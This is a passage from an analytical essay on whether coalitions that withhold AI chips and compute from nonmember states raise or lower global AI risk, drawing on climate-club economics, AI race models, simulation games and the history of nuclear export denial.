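# Whether excluding states from AI inputs raises or lowers global AI risk

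## AI inputs, exclusion, and the comparison with a climate club

Training and running advanced artificial intelligence takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the production of those chips and the machines that make them, so the governments there have a large say in who can build the most capable systems. The United States has used that power against China since October 2022, mainly to protect a military and commercial lead. Several researchers have proposed another use, in which a coalition of states would agree on safety rules for AI and withhold the means of building it from any state that doesn't join.

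Withholding AI inputs from non-members resembles a climate club, a proposal in which a group of states shares a carbon price and puts tariffs on countries that do not join. A tariff costs an outsider money but does little to change how it generates its electricity, whereas withholding chips interferes directly with the activity that worries the coalition. The excluded state may take longer to build dangerous systems, but it may also build them in greater secrecy and haste, with less safety work and no wish to let inspectors in.

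### What a coalition can withhold

AI inputs are things that a state needs to build or run advanced AI and that another state can withhold. They are chips, the equipment and software for making chips, remote computing (renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre), model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy and run) and access to finished models over the internet. Exclusion, or denial, means withholding any of these from a state or its companies. A nonmember is a state outside the coalition, and it bears the penalty.

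Chips get most of the attention because so few firms make them. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each sensitive item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. A state that loses its supply keeps the chips it has, but newer generations soon outperform them. The pressure therefore builds over months and years, whereas withdrawing access to a model takes effect the same day.

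States have long refused strategic technology to rivals, as Western countries did with their Cold War embargoes. The current US controls began with hardware. The rules of October 2022 required licences to export certain advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts to China and, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), restricted "U.S. persons" from supporting some kinds of production in Chinese factories. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three layers of denial: first the chips, then the tools for making them, then the components needed to make those tools.

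Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by designing versions for China that fell just under the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H800 exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. After the Commerce Department restricted the H800 in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Washington also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment, and in 2024 it restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

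Since 2025 the United States has both loosened and tightened its controls. The Biden administration's last major rule sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and restricted the weights of the most advanced closed American models. The Trump administration rescinded that rule. It first required a licence to sell the H20 to China, then in August 2025 approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it issued a rule that could allow sales of the H200, which the technology site Tom's Hardware estimates has roughly six times the H20's performance. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that the rule could let China import as much computing power as 2.3 million H200s. China then stopped the chips at customs, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls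 to remote computing in third countries, which its export bureau presented as a way to stop circumvention (BIS, 2026). China can still buy older types of chip technology, materials and some equipment, and smugglers bring in some of the controlled chips.

### Global AI risk

Global AI risk is the sum of three expected harms: misuse, such as a criminal group using a model to design a pathogen; accidents and loss of control, where a system does serious damage that nobody intended; and conflict between states that AI provokes or worsens. The sum includes harms that begin in any country, because borders offer little protection against them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) give several reasons for this in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. People anywhere can reach many models online, thieves may copy closed ones, and an agent designed in one country can do harm in another.

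A lead for the coalition therefore does not by itself reduce global risk. Suppose that exclusion sets a nonmember's laboratories back by a year, and that the coalition's own laboratories, sure of their lead, spend the year racing one another. An assessment of global risk has to weigh the delay against the racing. A government that cares only about its national position would weigh these effects differently, and much of the case for the US controls rests on national advantage.

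### How a climate club works

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country does best by leaving the cuts to others. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) quantifies this free-rider problem. Suppose one more ton of carbon dioxide does γ dollars of damage worldwide, and a country with a share θ of world output suffers the same share of the damage. A government that considers only its own interest will cut emissions until avoiding the next ton costs θγ. If the worldwide damage is $25 a ton, a country with a tenth of world output acts as though the damage were $2.50.

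The world carbon price, averaged over countries by size, is γ times the sum of their squared shares, Σθ². For ten equal countries that sum is 0.1, so the world price would be a tenth of the efficient level. With the actual distribution of GDP, it is about 12% of the efficient level.

Voluntary treaties barely improve on this. Members set a carbon price that reflects the damage emissions do to all of them, so each new member raises the cost of membership for the rest. A country that leaves avoids this cost and keeps most of the benefit. In Nordhaus's simplest case, where countries are identical, only treaties with two or three members are stable.

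His remedy is a club that countries either join fully or stay out of. Members commit to a minimum carbon price, say $25 a ton, which they can reach through a tax or tradable permits. They also put a uniform tariff of a few per cent on all imports from nonmembers, whatever the carbon content of the goods.

Nordhaus calculated whether the United States would join a club of rich countries with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and benefiting from other countries' efforts, and loses $1.2 billion by joining, so it stays out. A 4% tariff on non-members reverses the choice. The United States now loses $15.6 billion a year in trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins, because it levies the tariff on the remaining outsiders. Overall, joining leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out, with more of the incentive coming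 from the trade gains of membership than from the trade losses it avoids.

He then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff secured all the potential gains from cooperation. At $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and at middling tariffs the average global carbon price was lower than under a $50 target because most countries preferred to pay the penalty. A club with stricter requirements needs a heavier penalty, and this should hold as much for safety rules as for carbon.

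### What tariffs do to outsiders' emissions

The comparison with AI usually assumes that a tariff on a nonmember does not increase its pollution and probably reduces it. Nordhaus's model cannot test this assumption because it takes each country's output as given, so a tariff can lower emissions only by persuading a country to join. A test would have to separate the tariff's direct effect on a nonmember's emissions, through its production and energy use, from the effect of inducing it to adopt a carbon price.

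Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimated both with a model of 19 countries and regions and 18 industries in which output, wages and energy prices all adjust. For the direct effect, they first let every government set a carbon tax in its own interest, then let every government add border taxes, also in its own interest. The border taxes lowered world emissions by a further 1.3%. Globally optimal carbon taxes would lower them by 37.6% from the same starting point, so border taxes achieved only 3.4% of the possible reduction.

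The small total conceals movements in opposite directions:

| Change in CO2 emissions from the 2014 baseline | Self-interested carbon taxes only | With border taxes added |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −21.2% | −22.2% |
| China | −8.3% | −9.8% |
| India | −5.3% | −6.9% |
| United States | −1.9% | −4.0% |
| Russia | +3.5% | +7.1% |
| Canada | +3.5% | +8.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | +4.8% | +11.5% |
| World | −5.4% | −6.6% |

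Border taxes do little for three reasons. They depend on the average carbon intensity of a whole national industry, so no single firm gains by becoming cleaner. They apply only to traded goods, and industries that trade little produce over 80% of the carbon dioxide from production. They also lower the world price of energy, so countries that hardly tax carbon burn more fuel, which is why Russian and Saudi emissions rise. In this scenario every country taxes every other, so the figures are only a rough guide to a club's tariff on a lone holdout. They do show that border taxes can directly raise or lower a particular country's emissions.

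Using a second model, Casey, Meng and Rudik found in *Are carbon tariffs climate policy?* that an American carbon tariff would lower foreign emissions but raise American ones. The net cut would be half what the tariff and a domestic carbon tax would achieve together.

Border taxes cut emissions far more when they are used to induce countries to join a climate club. When Farrokhi and Lashkaripour turned the same taxes into penalties that a country could escape by joining, every country in their model joined. A club started by the European Union alone could sustain a carbon price of $36 a ton and cut world emissions by 13.4%. With the United States as a co-founder, the figures rose to $53 and 18.6%, and with China as well, to $89 and 28.0%. Globally optimal taxes would cut emissions by 41.0%. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour chose the highest carbon price at which all countries would still join, so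 the threat of the penalty is enough and no country ends up paying it.

All of this evidence comes from models. In *Climate club politics*, Unger reviewed 136 publications and the record of existing clubs, and found no club of the kind Nordhaus described and none that uses tariffs. The tariff evidence supports only the claim that the direct effect on outsiders' emissions is small in total and mixed across countries, so a climate club that has to carry out its threat does the climate little harm.

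### Why the side effect of denying AI inputs has no fixed sign

Nordhaus's distinction between external and internal penalties helps explain why AI differs from climate. An external penalty comes from a relationship between the countries that is separate from the problem they share. For example, under a treaty to preserve whales, a government might punish an uncooperative country with a duty on imports of related products. Tariffs are also external to the climate problem. Denying chips to a country because of how it develops AI is an internal penalty, since it directly changes the country's AI development.

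A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage however it was produced, but the danger from an AI system depends on how carefully it is built as well as on how capable it is. Let *s* be the proportion by which denial cuts the chance that a nonmember builds a dangerous system in a given period, and *c* the proportion by which it raises the chance that such a system, once built, causes a disaster. The risk from that nonmember is then multiplied by (1 − *s*)(1 + *c*), so it rises whenever *c* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). If denial halves the first chance, exclusion raises the risk only if the second more than doubles. If denial cuts the first by only a fifth, an increase of just over a quarter in the second is enough. Weak or leaky denial is therefore the most likely to do net harm, if it still provokes haste and secrecy. Nobody has measured either quantity well, and the logic of exclusion does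 not determine which is larger.

The two penalties also have different effects on the states that impose them. A tariff brings club members revenue and better terms of trade, while an embargo on chips costs the seller sales. Members of an AI coalition would therefore be constantly tempted to resume exports, a temptation that members of Nordhaus's club do not face. Nonmembers can also retaliate, which Nordhaus assumed they would not do. The Congressional Research Service reports that China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets in response to the US controls.

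The arithmetic above covers only one nonmember. A fuller account includes four channels through which exclusion can change global AI risk.

Exclusion affects risk partly by changing how fast the nonmember gains dangerous capability. A laboratory with fewer chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users, and slowing China's development is one stated purpose of the US controls. Denial should therefore lower risk, at least for a time. But it also gives the nonmember a reason to make its own chips and to find methods that need less computing power, both of which Belfield lists among the dangers of his own proposal. If the nonmember succeeds, the coalition permanently loses its leverage over it.

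Exclusion may also affect how carefully both sides develop AI. An excluded state may drop safety work to catch up, or it may conclude that it cannot win and stop racing. The coalition's developers may use a longer lead to test their systems properly or to go faster. Trager and colleagues observe that competition among firms and states can push them into greater risks. As well as adding competition, exclusion changes the gap between competitors, and theory and evidence are needed to determine how that gap affects caution.

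Exclusion can also change the number of independent developers, and each additional one is another place where an accident, a theft or a reckless decision can happen. High costs and scarce chips keep most states out of frontier development, and denying them inputs strengthens that barrier. But a state that would otherwise have rented computing power or used a foreign model may decide it needs a national programme if it cannot count on either.

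The last channel is whether states can reach agreements and verify from outside that others are keeping to them. A coalition that controls chips has something to offer in exchange for inspections. It can also see where computing power is going. Belfield suggests that a basic registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies. Such a registry would not include chips that a nonmember makes for itself.

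*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticizes a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan argues that verification needs visibility where the risks are, including in states the coalition does not trust, and that states are unlikely to comply with rules they had no part in writing. This objection is strong against a coalition that excludes rivals permanently, but weaker against one that would supply them with chips in return for inspection.

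### Exclusion with and without terms

Conditional exclusion denies a state AI inputs until it meets stated safety terms, while unconditional exclusion has no stated terms for ending. Only the conditional kind can work like the tariff in a climate club, which gives nonmembers a reason to join. A nonmember has reason to accept safety rules if it would lose less than *pV* by complying, where *V* is the value of the inputs it would regain and *p* is its estimate of the probability that the coalition would supply them. Under unconditional exclusion, *p* is close to zero, so the nonmember has almost no reason to comply, however much the denial hurts. The side effects of denial remain.

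Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the clearest conditional design. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether states enforce them. Participating states would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that pass, and a country that failed could come into compliance and ask for reassessment. The agreement would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips and leave the rest of the chip trade unchanged. Belfield would build the system in stages, starting with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then adding custody records with random audits, then security features in the chips themselves, and finally making supply conditional on safety compliance.

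He concedes that the scheme would tempt states to smuggle chips, divide the world into states that are allowed them and states that are not, and could add to tension with China. He argues that current controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would give it a way to regain access. But he thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. Exclusion would then be conditional for countries such as the United Arab Emirates but still close to unconditional for China, the state that matters most.

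Trager and colleagues propose a broader scheme called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would certify whole countries based on their laws and their ability to enforce them, and would leave national regulators to supervise individual firms. Civil aviation already works similarly. The US aviation authority checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Under the proposal, certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

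The import ban in this scheme resembles Nordhaus's tariff. It takes customers and revenue from the nonmember but lets its laboratories keep their chips. Of the two penalties, the export ban is the one with uncertain side effects, so a coalition could in principle try the import ban first. But an import ban gives little leverage over a government that wants AI for its army or its own officials, and the scheme covers only civilian AI anyway.

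Trager and colleagues also propose countering the temptation to keep selling by making each member's own certification conditional on enforcing the trade rules. However, they add in a note that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for exports, because governments already restrict chips for other reasons. A rival that met every safety standard might therefore still estimate *p* to be well below one.

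Current US controls are mostly unconditional. Their declared aims are to keep the American lead, slow China's development of competing capabilities and limit military use, and China cannot meet any of these by adopting a safety standard. According to the vendor Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, an applicant to export H200 chips must show that the sale will not reduce American supply, that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures and that the chips have passed independent security testing. These conditions apply to the shipment, and no promise about how China develops AI would satisfy them.

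Washington has used the controls to bargain for things other than AI safety. In July 2025 it dropped the licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found mixed signals in the events of January 2026, when H200 sales reopened while Congress considered new limits on remote computing. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that access depends on trade leverage and on who holds office in Washington, which would make a later offer of chips in exchange for safety commitments harder to believe. Such an offer may also appeal less to a state that has begun to build its own supply, as China's refusal of the H200 at customs suggests.

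The controls can therefore show how far denial slows a large and capable state and, to some extent, how its developers and diplomats behave while it lasts. They cannot show whether China would have accepted safety terms in return for chips, because nobody made the offer, and in the climate models that inducement accounts for nearly all of a club's benefit. The controls may also harm cooperation more than a conditional club would, since an excluded state with no way to regain access has less to lose by refusing to talk. They probably understate the delay that full denial would cause, because licences, redesigned chips and smuggling have made the denial incomplete.

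China's drive for independence began before the controls. Its government adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030, so Chinese firms would have built some of what they have built since 2022 even without the controls.

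## What models and simulation games of an AI race predict

How carefully a state develops AI after losing access to chips depends partly on what its rivals do, and their behaviour depends on what they expect from it. Researchers study this interaction with race models, in which each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed. Most of these models include something that a chip embargo would change, such as the gap between rivals or the harm from losing, although none was designed to study an embargo. The models can help identify the conditions under which exclusion lowers or raises risk, but they don't provide an estimate of the size of the effect, because their numbers are mostly illustrative.

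### The lead and the enmity between rivals

The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). These symbols are unrelated to the *s* and *c* used earlier for the effects of denial. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

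A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad. The model does not cover teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

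Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Alternatively, it can try to win by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Since it starts Δ behind, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and victory is then worth about *s* − Δ. It will accept defeat as long as

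(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.10 and an enmity of 0.40, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If denying chips to the second team doubles the lead and changes nothing else, safety rises to 0.50. But the excluded team may also come to see defeat as worse. If its enmity rises to 1.0, safety falls to 0.20, lower than before the denial.

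| | Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Denial doubles the lead | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Denial doubles both the lead and enmity | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Denial doubles the lead and raises enmity to 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 80% |

In this model, exclusion reduces risk only if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the second team's, so the relevant enmity is how the excluded state would view a victory by the coalition.

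Exclusion could raise that enmity without making anyone angrier, because 1 − *e* is what the loser gains from a rival's success. A state that expects the coalition to withhold finished models as well as chips will expect to gain less. A promise to share lowers enmity. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner pledges half the prize to causes that the loser regards as 40% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, this multiplies enmity by 0.625, which would raise the leader's safety in the last row of the table from 0.20 to 0.32. A coalition that offered to readmit a nonmember on stated safety terms might also lower enmity, provided the nonmember believed the offer.

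Exclusion can also add a competitor, if a state that can no longer rent computing power starts its own programme. Armstrong and colleagues modelled *n* teams that know each other's capabilities, each drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is less than the enmity between teams, *e*, the average risk is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). If µ is 0.30 and *e* is 0.40, the average risk is 75% with two teams and 81% with three, because the typical gap between first and second shrinks. A newcomer far behind the top two adds no risk, since only the gap between those two matters. For the same reason, denying chips to a third-placed state does not reduce risk in this model if the two leading developers both belong to the coalition.

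The model omits much that matters for exclusion. It does not represent time, so it cannot capture the most direct benefit of denial, which is delaying a dangerous system. It also assumes that the most capable team always wins, that the losers never go on to build anything, and that the leader spends its whole lead on safety, which real developers may not do. Later models relax some of these assumptions, and in several of them a wider gap between teams can raise risk even if enmity stays the same.

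### What rivals know, and when a laggard gambles

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that the weaker side can win by luck. How often it does depends on "decisiveness", which is how reliably a small advantage in performance brings victory. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states take more care. When it is extremely high, the better performer always wins, and the leader's safety is again the lead divided by enmity.

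In that extreme case, their formulas also set the laggard's safety at 1 − *e* times the leader's. In the example above, the laggard's safety is 0.15 before denial and 0.30 if denial only doubles the lead. If enmity also rises to 1.0, the laggard takes no precautions. The laggard's precautions don't affect risk as long as only the winner deploys anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk was higher in races where the loser also runs dangerous tests. This is partly because each side gains less from its own precautions when the other side may cause the disaster anyway.

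The researchers mainly study what rivals know about each other. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does, unless decisiveness is high. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, secrecy became safer once the measure of decisiveness passed 6. The researchers associate high decisiveness with the last stages of a race, when everyone can see what it would take to finish.

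In this model, exclusion widens the capability gap, which lowers risk if both sides can see how wide it is. But exclusion also gives the excluded state a reason to hide its progress, and a state that knows its own capability is low but doesn't know its rival's takes fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. The case shows a state racing hard because it wrongly believed it was behind, but it is weak evidence that the model is right, because they chose it as an illustration.

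A laggard that can still win has to choose between giving up and taking more risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled this choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper they describe as preliminary. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state runs a higher risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it knows how to build than if it deploys a weaker one. The laggard therefore has to take more risk than the leader to reach the same level of performance.

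The outcome depends on the rivals' enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's inferior technology decides the race. If the product is very low, neither side deploys anything until it is safe. If it is moderate, the laggard waits, and the race is safer with a gap than with a tie. If it is high, the laggard deploys at once, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little need to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner who is slightly too far back can win only by cutting a corner.

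Exclusion widens the gap and may raise enmity, both of which can lead a cautious competitor to gamble. It also makes the laggard's technology less likely to succeed, which discourages gambling. Mild denial of a hostile and capable state is therefore the most dangerous kind, because that state falls behind but keeps a real chance of winning. Severe denial could reduce the risk by making an attempt to win hopeless.

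*Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will avoid risky technology unless it catches up, so a coalition would reduce risk by keeping it from catching up. When the laggard is hostile and capable, Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might make the world safer either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. They warn against applying this too generally, and think it may work better to reduce enmity or to dissuade both sides from deploying the technology.

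*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to modelling chip denial, because it varies the price developers pay for compute. Each developer divides its spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious or productive than its rivals often makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more so can often do harm. Denying chips to a nonmember is loosely comparable to subsidising the coalition's developers, although a subsidy adds computing power to the race and denial removes it. If the result carries over, exclusion would be safest when the coalition's developers are far more careful or productive than the nonmember's, and could backfire when the difference is modest.

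### Whether the leader uses its lead to slow down

A longer lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when a leader would do so without being forced by a government. They model two firms, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to one. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is below one. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits. The probability of disaster never falls as that gap widens. A firm's profits grow by a proportion α for each unit of capability it adds and shrink by a proportion β for each unit its rival adds.

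There are three possible regimes, depending on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing would have the same value as it actually has.

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)**, permanent restraint cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing.
- **Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α**, both racing and restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
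- **Above (1 − *g*)α**, restraint can persist, but constant racing by both firms cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0.

Under restraint, a leader that has reached the limit of safety slows to the speed of safety research while the follower catches up, and then both advance together. A leader already past the limit may stop completely. In either case, the leader gives up the lead that exclusion aims to protect.

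Whether a leader will wait for the follower depends partly on the size of its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses the values above and a hazard of 0.9, the leader starts at the limit of safety with a lead of 0.10 units of capability. Their formulas imply that waiting for the follower and then pacing together is worth 0.370 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.345 for racing forever. With a lead of 0.50, waiting would be worth 0.337 and racing would still be worth 0.345, so the leader would do better to race. The leader benefits from waiting because the follower also slows down once it catches up, and a larger lead delays that benefit. In the middle regime, then, exclusion could raise risk by widening the gap. When the hazard is above the upper boundary, waiting is better for the leader than racing forever, however large the lead.

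Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's new capability only after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the other responds. If safety research moves at half of full speed (*g* = ½), a year of concealment gives a lead of half a year's progress. Where the hazard is in a middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. If exclusion pushes a nonmember into secrecy, it lengthens the delay and raises risk. Outside evaluators working inside the developers could shorten the delay. The model favours exclusion by leaving out risk from all but the most advanced system, so a careless follower does no damage until it takes the lead.

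Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion about the leader. They model a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. A leader and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win later, and if it does, it wins safely.

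Each state weighs the harm from a catastrophe against the value of a safe victory, which the model sets at 1. If its rival is pausing, a state will pause too when the harm is above a threshold, which rises with the rival's chance of winning. A wider gap between the states therefore makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. In the winner-takes-all case with moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, two level states will each join a pause if the harm is at least 0.76. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning when both pause, and it will pause however small the harm. The laggard will pause only if the harm is at least 1.57.

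Suppose the cost is 1. While the states are level, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. Once the gap opens, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. The laggard then wins 44% of the time, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 6.6%. It would be 15% if both raced and zero if both paused. Widening the gap therefore lowers the risk if both states would otherwise have raced, and raises it if both would otherwise have paused.

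Roussel and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about the leader because the two models reward it differently. The moratorium model has one prize at the end, and a frontrunner with a long lead will probably win it even if it pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits flow continuously, so a leader that slows down gives up growth for as long as it waits. The moratorium model is therefore a better guide if governments think of AI as a race with a finish line, and Fudenberg and Koh's model is better if they think of it as a permanent competition. The 15% figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

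The moratorium model also assumes that the prospect of a sufficiently terrible catastrophe will deter states from racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it will not once a race is under way. If the first state to deploy takes nearly everything, and a disaster would hit both states equally, waiting gives a state no protection from its rival's mistakes. It would suffer the same harm from a disaster whether it waited or deployed, so that harm does not affect its decision. The disagreement is about whether one state's restraint lowers the chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues hold that it does, because the state that pauses may still win. If Tan is right, a state that expects exclusion to make second place worthless has even more reason to hurry, and sharing the gains would reduce that pressure.

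*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The bargain can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range. This is closer to conditional exclusion than to the present US controls, because the laggard gains something by accepting limits.

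Most of these models treat the leading side as a single player, although a coalition would contain several competing laboratories. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under a common rule limiting their research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 4.1% under the rule. Gan took the 75% figure, like several other inputs, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it.

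The difference in risk arises partly because each laboratory wants to beat the others and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference to the contest for leadership, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25%. Excluding a foreign rival would leave this contest in place. A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A coalition that gains a year's lead over a nonmember will therefore probably also need to limit its own laboratories if it wants them to spend that year on safety.

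### Games played by people

Unlike real governments, the players in these models mostly calculate perfectly. Simulation games replace these idealized players with people. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, teams act as governments and AI companies and make decisions over a series of turns, while facilitators decide the consequences. Participants can threaten, bargain and misread each other in ways that the equations leave out.

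Simulation games are poor evidence about the effects of exclusion. The facilitators decide how much an embargo slows a team and how likely a hasty project is to end in disaster, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. The players face no real consequences, and each session depends on who takes part. To isolate the effect of denial, the organisers would have to run many sessions under otherwise identical rules and allow teams to withhold technology in only half of them. Without that comparison, a session in which an embargo leads to a crisis shows only that the sequence seemed plausible to the players.

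*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to the risk of the player who chose it, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as to the players' attitudes to risk.

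This gives some support to the idea that those who fall behind will take more risks. It is weaker evidence about a shared catastrophe, because a reckless player did not endanger the opponent. The players also fell behind because of the safety choices they and their opponents made. A state that falls behind because a rival has cut off its supply of chips might react more strongly, or might have fewer ways to catch up.

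## Past denial of nuclear and space technology

Past embargoes offer evidence of how real governments respond to exclusion, which the race models cannot provide. Since the 1950s the United States and other suppliers have denied many states the means of making nuclear weapons, and since the late 1990s the United States has excluded China from most of the US space programme. The record shows fairly well how fast the excluded programmes advanced, but much less about how safely they worked, because serious accidents are rare and governments often hide them.

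### Whether denial kept states from the bomb

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. States usually enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the rare isotope a bomb needs from the common one. They make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. Suppliers have therefore tried hardest to withhold enrichment and reprocessing equipment. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a German firm, but US occupation authorities refused to allow the sale, according to declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

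Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that refusing to supply nuclear technology no longer stops a determined state. He told MIT News that he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. The news site Nextgov reported in 2014 that he had counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technology. Kemp, quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million.

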